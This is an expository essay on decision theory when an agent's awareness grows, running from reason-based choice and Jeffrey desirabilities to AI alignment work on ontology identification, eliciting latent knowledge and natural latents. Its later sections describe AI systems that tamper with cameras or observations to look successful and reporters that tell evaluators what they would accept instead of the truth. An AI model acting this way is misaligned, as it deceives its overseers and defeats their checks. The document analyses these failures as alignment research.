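Kelvin Lancaster proposed in 1966 that people want the characteristics of goods, such as the protein in food, rather than the goods themselves. He offered this as the answer to the complaint about new products that Karni and Vierø quote. In his theory, a new good is only a new way of getting things people already wanted. Suppose a shopper cares only about protein and fibre. A dollar's worth of yoghurt contains 8 grams of protein and no fibre, and a dollar's worth of bran contains 2 grams of protein and 10 of fibre. A new snack bar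 offers 4 grams of each per dollar. Half a dollar spent on each of the old foods gives 5 grams of each, so the shopper has no reason to buy the bar. If the bar offered 6 grams of each, a shopper who used to split their money equally would do better with it. Whether someone who bought only yoghurt would also do better depends on how much protein they would give up for fibre, and their old purchases are some evidence about that.

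### One ranking behind many preferences

Franz Dietrich, whose theorem on changing awareness lets utilities as well as credences change, worked with the philosopher Christian List to turn this idea into a general theory. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, start from the observation that an outcome has countless properties but only some of them matter to the agent at a given time. They call these the agent's motivating reasons. Let *M* be the set of motivating properties, and let *M*(*x*) be the properties in *M* that outcome *x* has. A weighing relation, written ≥ here, ranks bundles of properties, and the agent's preferences follow from it:

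*x* is at least as good as *y* for the agent if and only if *M*(*x*) ≥ *M*(*y*).

The weighing relation stays fixed, so preferences between outcomes change only when *M* does. A politician who thinks only about cheap oil may favour invading a country that produces it, but may oppose the invasion once they also care that it means war.

Dietrich and List leave open what makes a property motivating. The agent must at least be able to conceive of it. Someone can't care whether the number of grains of sand is even or odd if their world model doesn't distinguish the two. But conceiving of a property may not be enough. The politician may know that the invasion means war and remain unmoved until they understand what war is like, or until something draws their attention to it.

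The theory rests on two axioms:

- Same properties: if two outcomes have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
- Irrelevant additions: if further properties become motivating, but neither *x* nor *y* has any of them, the agent's preference between *x* and *y* stays the same.

Dietrich and List prove that an agent satisfies both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates its preferences for every possible *M*. The proof uses their assumption that the intersection of any two possible motivating sets is also a possible motivating set.

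Suppose *x* has the same bundle of motivating properties under the set *M* as *x*′ has under another set *M*′, and likewise for *y* and *y*′. Replacing both sets with their intersection removes nothing from any of the four bundles, so by the axiom of irrelevant additions the agent's preferences stay the same. Under the intersection, *x* and *x*′ have the same motivating properties, as do *y* and *y*′, so the agent is indifferent within each pair. It therefore prefers *x* to *y* under *M* exactly when it prefers *x*′ to *y*′ under *M*′, which means its preferences depend only on the bundles.

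The weighing relation may be circular even though the agent's preferences never are. Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars. One is fast and big, one is fast and environmentally friendly, and one is big and environmentally friendly. A buyer could satisfy both axioms while weighing "fast" above "big", "big" above "environmentally friendly", and "environmentally friendly" above "fast". This circle causes no problem as long as every car has two of the properties, because a buyer who cares about all three never has to compare single properties. But if three new cars went on sale, each with exactly one of the properties, the buyer would have to rank them in a circle. The theory rules this out, so the weighing relation would have to change. A new outcome can therefore force a change in the agent's values even if all its properties are familiar.

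Dietrich and List rule out such circles by requiring that for every combination of properties that can occur together, some outcome has exactly that combination. If the agent also ranks lotteries, the weighing relation becomes a function *W* that gives each bundle a number, and the utility of an outcome *x* is *W*(*M*(*x*)).

### Recovery with memory loss

Suppose the clinic's program has worked with several diseases and evaluates outcomes by three properties, namely whether the patient is alive, is free of symptoms and has an intact memory. Its designers have compared lotteries over four outcomes, and the results fit weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for these properties. Then drug A turns out to cure some patients but erase their memory, an outcome the program has never encountered.

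| Outcome | Alive (1.5) | Free of symptoms (1) | Memory intact (0.5) | Total | On the clinic's old scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| Still ill | yes | no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Still ill, with memory loss | yes | no | no | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Death | no | no | no | 0 | −2 |
| Recovery with memory loss (new) | yes | yes | no | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The last column subtracts 2 from each total, so that full recovery is still worth 1 and staying ill is still worth 0. Recovery with memory loss is then worth 0.5, a value nobody had to specify. If half of the 60% of patients who recover on drug A lose their memory, drug A is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. Everyone who recovers on drug B keeps their memory, so B is still worth 0.5, and the program switches to B.

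The calculation depends on adding up the weights. The four old outcomes show that memory loss lowers an outcome's value by 0.5 for someone who is ill, but not how much it does so for someone who is otherwise well. The reduction might be 1.5 for a person who could have gone back to work, and then recovery with memory loss would be worth −0.5, less than staying ill. Dietrich and List's axioms allow this, because adding weights is only a special case of their theory. Holism is the view that the force of one reason depends on which others are present. If holism is right about health, the new outcome has no value until somebody compares it with the others.

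Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, ask when an observer can predict choices from options that the agent has not met before. Even the broadest of their three prediction rules covers a new menu only if the agent would see the same bundles of motivating properties in it as in some past menu. For example, the rule covers a past menu in which a new yoghurt has replaced an old one if the two differ only in ways the shopper ignores. To predict choices involving a new bundle, the observer must already know where the agent's weighing relation ranks it. Even if the bundle only recombines old properties, predicting the choice requires a further assumption, such as additive weights.

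### Desirability of propositions

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), had a different way of valuing things short of complete outcomes. Savage kept acts, states and outcomes apart, but Jeffrey treats them all as propositions. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, builds a framework that contains both theories as special cases. In Jeffrey's theory, every proposition that the agent gives some credence has a desirability, roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. If *X* and *Y* can't both be true, the desirability of "*X* or *Y*" is an average:

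des(*X* or *Y*) = [P(*X*) × des(*X*) + P(*Y*) × des(*Y*)] / [P(*X*) + P(*Y*)]

The desirability of "recovers" is then the average over all the ways of recovering that the agent has in mind, rather than a utility assigned to it as a final outcome. For a patient on drug A, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Desirability therefore differs from the weight of a property. Memory intact has a positive weight in the table, but for a patient on drug A, memory loss is good news because it happens only to those who recover. Its desirability is 0.5, compared with an average of 0.45 for all patients on the drug. A proposition's desirability can also change when the agent's credences do, even if the agent's tastes stay the same.

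Bradley (2015), in a draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, bases a theory of agents with limited awareness on Jeffrey's theory because it does not require a list of fully described outcomes. When awareness grows by refinement, the averaging rule limits how values can change. Suppose the program gave recovery on drug A a desirability of 1, and now distinguishes recovery with memory loss from recovery without it, each equally likely. The desirabilities of these two outcomes must average to that of recovery on drug A. If recovery on drug A and recovery without memory loss both have a desirability of 1, recovery with memory loss must too, so the program can't prefer to keep the patient's memory.

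So one of the old values has to change, much as the guest in Mahtani's flat had to give up one of two ratios. If the designers had full recovery in mind when they chose the 1, full recovery keeps that value and recovery on drug A falls to 0.75. If they chose it by looking at how patients on drug A actually fared, including their memory loss, recovery on drug A keeps the 1. With the same gap of 0.5, full recovery then rises to 1.25 and recovery with memory loss is worth 0.75.

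An expansion preserves more of the old values. Versions of Jeffrey's theory usually assign a desirability of 0 to a proposition that is certain. With credences of 0.6 in recovery and 0.4 in non-recovery, their desirabilities are 0.4 and −0.6. If the expansion adds dormancy, with a credence of 0.2 and a value of 0.7 on the clinic's scale, the average prospect improves slightly. The desirabilities of recovery and non-recovery therefore fall by 0.02, to 0.38 and −0.62, and dormancy gets 0.08. The gap between recovery and non-recovery is still 1.

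Bradley's notion of conditional desirability turns this into a rule. The desirability of *X* supposing that *Y* is true is des(*X* and *Y*) − des(*Y*). Supposing that the disease doesn't become dormant, recovery is worth 0.4 and non-recovery −0.6, as before. The matching rule for values preserves the differences between old desirabilities, just as reverse Bayesianism preserves the ratios between old credences.

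Neither rule produces the 0.7 for dormancy. *Changing Your Mind* (Bradley 2017) distinguishes forming a new opinion from revising an old one, and giving dormancy a value means forming a new one. *Revising incomplete attitudes* (Bradley 2009) uses a set of permissible probability and desirability functions to represent an agent that has not yet made up its mind. The functions in the program's set could all value recovery 1 higher than non-recovery but differ on the value of dormancy. The program forms an opinion by narrowing the set, but the theory does not determine which functions should remain.

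### Do the values survive a new model?

Values attached to properties should survive a change of model if the new model still has those properties. The corridor is the best case for this approach. De Blanc's translation of the goal "third cell of four" gave some utility to both the third and the fourth of the five cells. If the designers had instead recorded that they wanted the agent next to the right end, the goal would pick out only the fourth cell. If they had recorded "two steps from the left end", it would pick out only the third. The agent can check either property by moving and looking, in either model.

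This works only if somebody records the right property. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that choices may not reveal which property that is. If someone takes coffee over peppermint tea because of the taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a theory on which they care only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. In the old corridor, the third cell had both recorded properties and no other cell had either, so no behaviour there could have shown which one mattered. Likewise, a clinic where no patient ever loses their memory gives no evidence about whether memory matters.

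The claim that new outcomes already have values also depends on what a property is. For simplicity, *A reason-based theory of rational choice* identifies a property with the set of outcomes that have it. That set contains only old outcomes, so it can't determine whether a new outcome has the property. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2013) treat a property as a description that picks out a set of outcomes. Among the candidates in an election, "at least 50 years old" and "at least 25 years in politics" may pick out the same people and still be different properties. A description can apply to an outcome that nobody has thought of, so the claim needs this second definition.

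Sometimes the property itself is new. Suppose the program had no notion of memory and cared only about whether patients were alive and free of symptoms, and "memory intact" then became a motivating property. Recovery with memory loss and illness with memory loss both lack this property, so by the axiom of irrelevant additions the program still prefers recovery between these two. Full recovery and ordinary illness both have it, so the axiom doesn't guarantee that the program keeps its preference between the two outcomes it has always known. If the designers had called the property "memory lost", the axiom would preserve the preference between the known outcomes but not guarantee the one between the outcomes with memory loss, though the wording should not matter this much.

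Dietrich and List also state a stronger axiom, under which a new property leaves the preference between two outcomes unchanged if both have it or both lack it. This axiom preserves the preferences within both pairs under either wording, but it rules out the interactions that holists believe in, and Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker axiom. Even the stronger axiom doesn't determine how to rank recovery with memory loss against illness with memory intact, and the choice between the drugs may depend on that comparison.

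Dietrich and List's weighing relation already ranks bundles containing properties that have not yet motivated the agent. For a person, this ranking could describe how they are disposed to react when they first think of a property, like the attitudes that Mahtani's solution to the shower case relies on. A program has such a disposition only if its designers or its training gave it one.

A property can also keep its name while its meaning changes. For most of history, a beating heart and a working brain went together, and "alive" covered both. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible for a heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that patients whose brains had permanently stopped working should count as dead. Suppose a program had given "alive" a weight of 1.5 based on earlier cases. Those cases fit both meanings,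 so the program could attach the weight to the heart or to the brain, and the old weight doesn't determine how to treat a patient who has only a beating heart.

Finally, the new model may lack the variable. If it describes patients only by whether their infection has cleared, the program can value a cleared infection by how often each property occurs with it. If all such patients are alive, 90% are free of symptoms and 80% have their memory intact, the total is 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.8, or 0.8 on the clinic's scale. This applies de Blanc's translation to properties instead of whole outcomes. The program needs only the separate frequencies when the weights add up, but when properties interact it also needs to know how often they occur together. In both cases, somebody first has to work out how the old properties relate to the new model.

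### Are weights more stable than utilities?

A defender of this approach can reply that weights over properties should need revision less often than utilities over outcomes. Ten yes-or-no properties that can occur in any combination make 1,024 possible outcomes but need only ten weights. An eleventh property doubles the number of outcomes, but the designers would have to set one new weight instead of 1,024 new utilities. Treatments and diagnoses also change, while people have presumably always wanted to be free of pain. The reply is strong when an outcome's value is the sum of the weights of its properties. If each combination has to be valued separately, an eleventh property can still require 1,024 new judgements.

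It is hard to test whether weights are stable. Dietrich and List describe a businessman who survives a plane crash, gives up making money and devotes his life to charity. They explain the change by new reasons that have begun to motivate him, but perhaps he always cared somewhat about charity and now gives it more weight. They leave open whether deliberation can change the weighing relation itself.

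The same difficulty arises with an apparent counterexample to the axiom of irrelevant additions. A diner prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. When he starts to care about wine and his taste in food becomes more refined, he switches to the organic restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, sophisticated food, must have become motivating too. That is plausible, but a theorist who can always add another property can reconcile the axiom with any evidence. Dietrich and List accept that their theory makes testable predictions only when combined with assumptions about which properties motivate people and when, or about how people weigh those properties.

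A program that puts weights on properties can also overlook a new kind of outcome. Suppose a new drug C suppresses every symptom while the infection goes on spreading. The patient is alive and free of symptoms, with their memory intact, so the program gives this outcome the same value as full recovery. The designers never needed a separate property for being cured, because in the past losing the symptoms had meant losing the disease. A program with a utility for each outcome would have had none for this one, provided it recognized the outcome as new, and the missing utility would have prompted somebody to ask the designers.

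The program could treat its weights as provisional and report to its designers whenever it meets a combination of properties that no earlier outcome had. It would then report recovery with memory loss but not drug C, because drug C's patients have the same combination of properties as patients who have fully recovered.

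## Finding old concepts inside a new model

Weights on properties help the clinic's program only if it can find those properties in its model. The designers wrote the first model by hand, so they know which variable stands for "memory intact". If the program later learns a better model from data, that model may consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers that together predict what happens to patients. Somebody then has to work out which of these numbers, if any, correspond to a patient's memory. Alignment researchers call this ontology identification.

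Economists who study unawareness rarely have to find old concepts inside a new model, because they assume the link between the old states and the new ones is known. In unawareness structures the modeller supplies the projections, and in Karni and Vierø's theory it is clear which finer states make up each old one.

### The diamond maximizer

The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The reference page *diamond maximizer* defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and it gives the AI an unphysically large computer. These assumptions remove two familiar obstacles to giving an AI the right goal, complicated human values and limited computing power. The AI still has to find the diamonds in its model of the world.

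*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) explains why it is hard to find old concepts inside a new model. Soares starts from AIXI, which considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to shorter programs. If designers care about how many diamonds the world contains, and not just about AIXI's reward signal, they need a way to count the diamonds. But AIXI describes the world only as a program with a record of actions and observations, and no part of that program has to be labelled "atom".

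Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, though the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. De Blanc's method could not find that part because it handles only small models with a finite number of states.

One response is to allow the AI only models that its designers can read, such as simulations of classical atoms. *Ontology identification problem* works through this case on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles, many of them about AI alignment. Like the agent that could conceive only of classical particles, this AI would explain quantum experiments by supposing that a huge classical computer was feeding it observations.

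Adding quantum models to the AI's list would correct its beliefs but not its goal. Suppose its utility function counts only classical carbon atoms. The quantum models contain none, so all those worlds get a utility of zero. Even if the AI is 99.9% sure that the world is quantum, it will prefer an action that makes one diamond in the unlikely classical world to one that makes a million diamonds in the quantum world. An AI that is indifferent to everything in the quantum worlds acts as it would if it gave them no probability.

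Even when the AI can find the carbon atoms, it may discover new kinds. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, but it slowly decays into nitrogen. The definition above includes carbon-14 by stipulating that any nucleus with six protons is carbon, however many neutrons it has. A designer who had never heard of neutrons could not have decided this in advance. Arbital compares this to deciding how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities of a person but not others. In such cases, finding the old concept in the new model also requires a new value judgement.

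A critic who commented on the Arbital page thought the difficulty came from the example, because diamond is so simple that it tempts designers to write a model and a definition by hand, which nobody expects to work for real goals. If an AI had learned from experience what "diamond" refers to, it could use the same learning method again after adopting a new theory. That is a good reply to the example, and learning from experience describes modern AI systems better than a hand-written definition does. But the designers would still have to know whether the AI had learned the concept they meant.

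### Rescuing the utility function

Suppose the link is known, so people understand exactly what the things they value consist of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discusses what they should do next in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. Suppose they valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat does not exist and stop caring about it, or they could keep caring about it. Yudkowsky recommends that they keep caring. By default, he argues, if X turns out to consist of Y, people should value Y as they valued X, so they should still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

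Yudkowsky accepts that consistency doesn't require this. Somebody who has stopped caring about warmth has coherent preferences, and so does somebody who now cares about moving particles. He is appealing to people who have not yet decided. If they value only what physics treats as basic, they may end up valuing nothing.

This advice covers the same cases as the economists' theory of refinement and is incomplete in the same way. If people had used "warmth" for both fireplaces and chili peppers, they would discover that the word referred to two different things and might decide to value only one.

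The main objection is that some terms refer to nothing. Physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and somebody might have come to value caloric. Caloric doesn't turn out to be made of something else, because it doesn't exist. The person could look for whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity, but that would be silly. Yudkowsky suggests going back to what the person valued before they adopted the theory. They liked being warm, adopted a false theory of warmth, and then came to value what the theory described, so they can drop the theory and still like being warm. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people who believed that goodness is whatever God wants and then came to think there is no God.

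It is not obvious how far back to look for false beliefs in the history of a moral view. The belief that God created all souls equal helped the movement against slavery, so someone who discarded every moral view with a false belief in its history might lose the view that everybody has equal rights. Yudkowsky lists several rules for deciding which views to keep but doesn't choose between them.

If a term in its old model refers to nothing, a program may have no other basis for deciding what to value. A person who stops believing in caloric still enjoys a warm room, but the clinic's program has only a number that its designers attached to a term. The reasons for that number are in the designers' heads or notes.

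### Values that depend on unobserved things

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave a more general account of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). It concerns latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly. An infection that explains two positive test results is a latent variable, and so is a friend's happiness. Wentworth argues that human values mostly concern latent variables. People want their friends to be happy, not just look happy, and they care about strangers they will never meet.

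People can care about latent variables in their own models of the world, and those variables may not correspond to anything real. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world would satisfy the wish. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means. An AI that uses the person's model may make bad predictions, but the variables the person cares about may not be defined in a better one.

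Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country, but hardly any of the pictures show it. People rank these worlds low only when they notice the mass graves, so the AI learns that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

The same reasoning limits what economists can learn from a person's choices. Those choices depend on the person's estimates of latent variables, so economists can't infer from them what the person would want where the estimates are wrong, or how much the person cares about people the choices never affect. Economists mostly avoid this problem by using outcomes that somebody can verify. That is reasonable for contracts and insurance, but it leaves out the wish that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere.

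### Translating or imitating

In the best-known version of the problem, the new model belongs to an AI and the old one to the people who use it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the vault carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine.

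To predict the video correctly, the AI's internal calculation must take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to use that calculation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can label the answers only in simple situations where they are sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would fit these labels perfectly:

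- The direct translator converts the AI's model into human terms. If the AI's model describes what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people would be fooled, and the labels include no such cases. If the people who write the labels make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

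The direct translator maps the AI's model to the human one, so it runs in the same direction as de Blanc's φ and the economists' projections. De Blanc's program finds φ by comparing the two models, but training has to find the direct translator from examples, and those examples also fit a function that doesn't translate between the models.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers have the same measurements, so they can check an answer about temperature directly but not one about sunshine, which nobody measures. The theorem is that feedback-based training that depends only on the AI's behaviour is never certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct,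 because it may instead produce one that gives the answers its evaluators would accept.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title implies. It rules out certainty but not a good chance of success, and it does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings as well as its answers.

### Natural latents

Those methods need something to look for. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is sure to have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants her variable Λ to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers. She can be sure of this only if Λ meets two conditions:

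- Mediation: given Λ, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Λ explains everything that the two observations have in common.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A variable that meets both is a natural latent. Bob's variable has to satisfy only mediation.

Suppose the observations are two blood samples from one patient. Each sample shows the patient's blood group, along with measurement errors unrelated to the other sample. Alice's variable is the blood group, which meets both conditions. If some value of Bob's variable were compatible with both group A and group O, then by mediation the samples would be independent given that value, and the first would sometimes show A while the second showed O. Since that never happens, every value of Bob's variable must determine the blood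 group, even if Bob has no word for it.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the first sample as his variable, because once he knows it, he can learn nothing more about it from the second. If Alice's variable must be a function of any variable Bob might use, it must be a function of the first sample alone. By the same argument, it must also be a function of the second alone.

A small example shows what can happen without redundancy. Suppose the clinic tests each patient twice for an infection. Alice and Bob explain the results with different conditions:

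| | Alice's "infected" | Bob's "ill" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50% | 39% |
| Chance of a positive test with the condition | 90% | 100% |
| Chance of a positive test without it | 10% | 18% |
| Both tests positive | 41% | 41% |
| Both tests negative | 41% | 41% |
| One positive and one negative | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of the condition after one positive and one negative | 50% | 0% |

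The models make the same predictions about the two tests, and in both the tests are independent given the condition. But "infected" can't be a function of "ill", because "ill" divides patients into groups of 39% and 61%, while "infected" divides them in half. If the program's goal is to treat everyone with at least a 50% chance of having the condition, it treats patients with mixed results under Alice's model but not under Bob's, and no result of the two tests could show which model is right.

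The two models' predictions differ once a third test is added. Alice expects three positives in 36.5% of patients and Bob in 39.4%. With twenty tests, the majority result in either half of the tests would nearly always show whether a patient was infected in Alice's sense, so "infected" would almost meet the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because few real concepts meet its conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In their example, somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about twice that, or 0.12 bits.

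Nearly all the uncertainty in this average comes from coins that are almost fair, for which the majority could go either way. An agent that only observes coins will seldom see one of these, but an agent that acts on the world may create many.

Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. This suggests why de Blanc's agent could have kept a goal about the temperature of a room when it moved from classical to quantum physics. But the observations in the example are the detailed states of the chunks, which the two theories describe differently. The theorem applies directly only to observations for which both theories make the same predictions, such as the readings of two thermometers.

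Other requirements limit what the theorem covers:

- The old and new models must agree about the two observations. Agents usually change models because the old one made bad predictions, so this holds only for the parts of the world that the old model got right.
- A natural latent must exist, and for many pairs of observations there is none.
- Somebody still has to find the function. The theorem guarantees that Bob's variable determines the blood group but not that anyone knows how to read it off.
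- The goal must concern a natural latent, and nothing ensures that people's values do.

The economists assume a projection from the new states to the old ones. Wentworth and Lorell go further by giving conditions under which one must exist for a particular concept.

### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that different minds tend to arrive at the same natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains what the observations have in common, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. As evidence, they mention that children learn new words from a handful of examples, that researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and that people can merge separately trained networks into one that works.

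*Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for such concepts without specifying them in advance. The experimenters trained a classifier on the internal representations of two language models, BERT and ELMo, to answer a yes-or-no question. The classifier first had to sort each case into one of several unnamed categories, and the experimenters then examined the categories it formed. Some matched categories that linguists already used, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others made distinctions that the standard labels don't, such as between large and small numbers.

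Both models learned from human-written text, so their concepts should overlap somewhat with human categories. This overlap is weaker evidence about an AI that learns from sensors or discovers new physics. Finding a concept in a network also doesn't show that it has the same boundaries as the human concept, and the unusual cases near the boundary matter most in an ontological crisis.

### Rewards defined by experiments

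Another approach is to define the goal so that it never needs translating. AIXI's reward never does, because it depends only on observations, but the agent could raise it by tampering with those observations. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, proposes a compromise. The reward depends on the state of the world, which the agent may not see at the time but must be able to learn about through some experiment.

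Kosoy first shows why attaching rewards to hidden states isn't enough. Suppose an agent has two actions, which lead to two states that always look alike. One state has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which action leads to which state and can never find out. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything.

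In Kosoy's theory, a state is a complete list of the probabilities of future observations, for every way the agent could act. A reward function gives each state a number, and if a state is indistinguishable from a 50:50 mixture of two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. Kosoy proves that every continuous reward function of this kind corresponds to an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state it began in. The agent doesn't have to run the experiment every time, which matters when running it does damage. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them.

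These rewards have a meaning in any model that predicts the agent's observations. In the corridor, "third cell" could mean "next to the right end" or "two steps from the left end", and both can serve as such rewards because the agent can test each one by experiment.

The designers therefore still have to choose between experiments that agreed in the old model. Kosoy leaves open how to extend a goal from one model to all of them, and doubts that de Blanc's method meets the averaging requirement in general. Among other options, Kosoy suggests preferring the extension with the shortest description. In the corridor, this would favour "next to the right end", which takes one step to test instead of two. The agent would then head for the fourth cell, as it would under de Blanc's translation.

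Karni and Kosoy build states in similar ways. For Karni, a state specifies the outcome of every act, and for Kosoy, it specifies the probabilities of observations under every course of action. Both avoid hidden states whose meaning could change with the theory. But Karni and Vierø let the agent discover new acts and outcomes, while Kosoy's agent has a fixed set of actions and observations.

A drawback of Kosoy's approach is that the agent can't care about anything it could never check. For example, a robot bodyguard might have to step in front of a bullet to save someone. The robot observes nothing after it is destroyed, so the approach treats all the futures that follow as the same state, whether or not the person survived. Kosoy considers letting the robot value such futures differently, with a human adviser to guide it, but had not yet proved that an agent could learn to act well this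 way.

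## Consistency of plans when awareness grows

A plan depends on the planner's model of the world, just as a goal does. Suppose the clinic's program plans to give each new patient drug A and switch to drug B after a month if the patient is still ill. Then it discovers that the disease can become dormant. A patient whose disease is dormant has neither recovered nor stayed ill in the old sense, so the plan doesn't cover them.

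Dynamic consistency means carrying out later the plan one judged best earlier. In the standard theory, an agent gets it for free. The expected utility of a plan is a sum over everything the agent might observe along the way:

EU(plan) = Σ P(*E*) × EU(the planned action after *E*, given *E*)

A plan's expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible observation. The action planned for one observation usually doesn't affect the other terms, so the best plan contains the best action for each observation. When the agent observes *E* and conditions on it, its new credences are the ones it used in the term for *E*, so it still prefers the action it planned.

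This argument works only if the list of possible observations is complete, but the program's sum had no term for dormancy. The sum's other terms are out of date too, because the program's new credences don't come from conditioning on anything in the old model.

Philosophers often call dynamic inconsistency irrational because an agent that expects to abandon its plan would give something up to commit itself in advance. But an agent that can't conceive of dormancy doesn't expect to abandon its plan. It also can't be what philosophers call a sophisticated planner, who predicts its later preferences and makes only plans it will carry out.

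An agent that suspects it is missing something may predict that its preferences will change once it finds out what. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who would rather go to the beach than stay at home, but who suspects they have overlooked some kind of weather and predicts they will prefer to stay at home once they think of it. By their present preferences, this person should pay a little now to commit to the beach, which means paying to act on less knowledge instead of more. Steele and Stefánsson consider this irrational, so on their view an agent shouldn't predict that awareness growth alone will reverse its preferences.

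Binding oneself can sometimes make sense. A father may have a vasectomy because he expects to forget how hard the sleepless nights were, in which case his earlier self knows more than his later self. It can also make sense when an experience may change someone so much that their later self is not just a better-informed version of their present self.

A similar principle for credences requires an agent's current credence to equal the average of the credences it expects to have once it is more aware. This allows large changes in credence. Suppose the beach-goer gives sun and cloud a credence of 0.4 each, and is sure that thinking of the missing weather will change these to either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal chances. Each credence still averages 0.4, so the beach-goer satisfies the principle, despite knowing that they will violate reverse Bayesianism.

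### Rankings, values and plans

When its awareness grows, an agent can be consistent by ranking its old acts as before, keeping its old values, or carrying out its old plan. Suppose the clinic's program ranks drug A above drug B and plans to prescribe A.

| Discovery | Still ranks A above B? | Keeps its old values? | Still prescribes A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug C is better than both | yes | yes | no |
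| A can cause a dormancy that is worse than staying ill | no | yes | no |
| Recovery on A leaves some fatigue, so the designers value it at 0.9 instead of 1 | yes | no | yes |
| A can cause the bad dormancy, but the clinic has promised to finish a trial of A | no | yes | yes |

An agent whose values translate and whose beliefs project, in the sense defined earlier, ranks its old acts as before. It still has a reason to drop its plan if it discovers a better act.

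In Vierø's intertemporal model, the agent keeps its values as its awareness grows but may change its plans. In every period, it makes a complete plan, including what to do if something new happens, and looking ahead it is consistent. After a discovery, it may look back and find that it has changed course, but it still considers the original plan right given what it could conceive of at the time.

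Such plans grow quickly. With two actions and one known outcome, the agent faces 618 possible histories after three periods, because each discovery adds outcomes that may recur and leaves open the possibility of further discoveries. A standard model that also began with four possibilities would have 64 histories. Vierø keeps the problem manageable with an axiom that the agent treats all unknowns alike, whenever they might be discovered.

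Another axiom, which Vierø calls perhaps the most controversial, requires the agent's attitude to the unknown to stay the same, so a run of bad surprises never makes it more fearful of the next one. Vierø defends this by arguing that the agent knows nothing about how good or bad undiscovered outcomes tend to be. This defence seems weak, since people who know nothing about a distribution usually have the most to learn from a few draws. If five surprises in a row had harmed patients, the clinic would have reason to fear the sixth.

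Vierø applies the model to an investor who owns a productive asset, such as a business that makes plastic for water bottles. Somebody may find a new use for the plastic or discover that it is toxic. Each surprise changes both the asset's price and the investor's expectations about future prices, so prices are more volatile than they would be with a fixed model. The investor is still as consistent as limited awareness allows.

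### Discoveries that blur credences

Vierø's agent always has precise credences. Vierø notes that a discovery might instead make people averse to ambiguity. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid have studied this possibility for a single, unexpected discovery.

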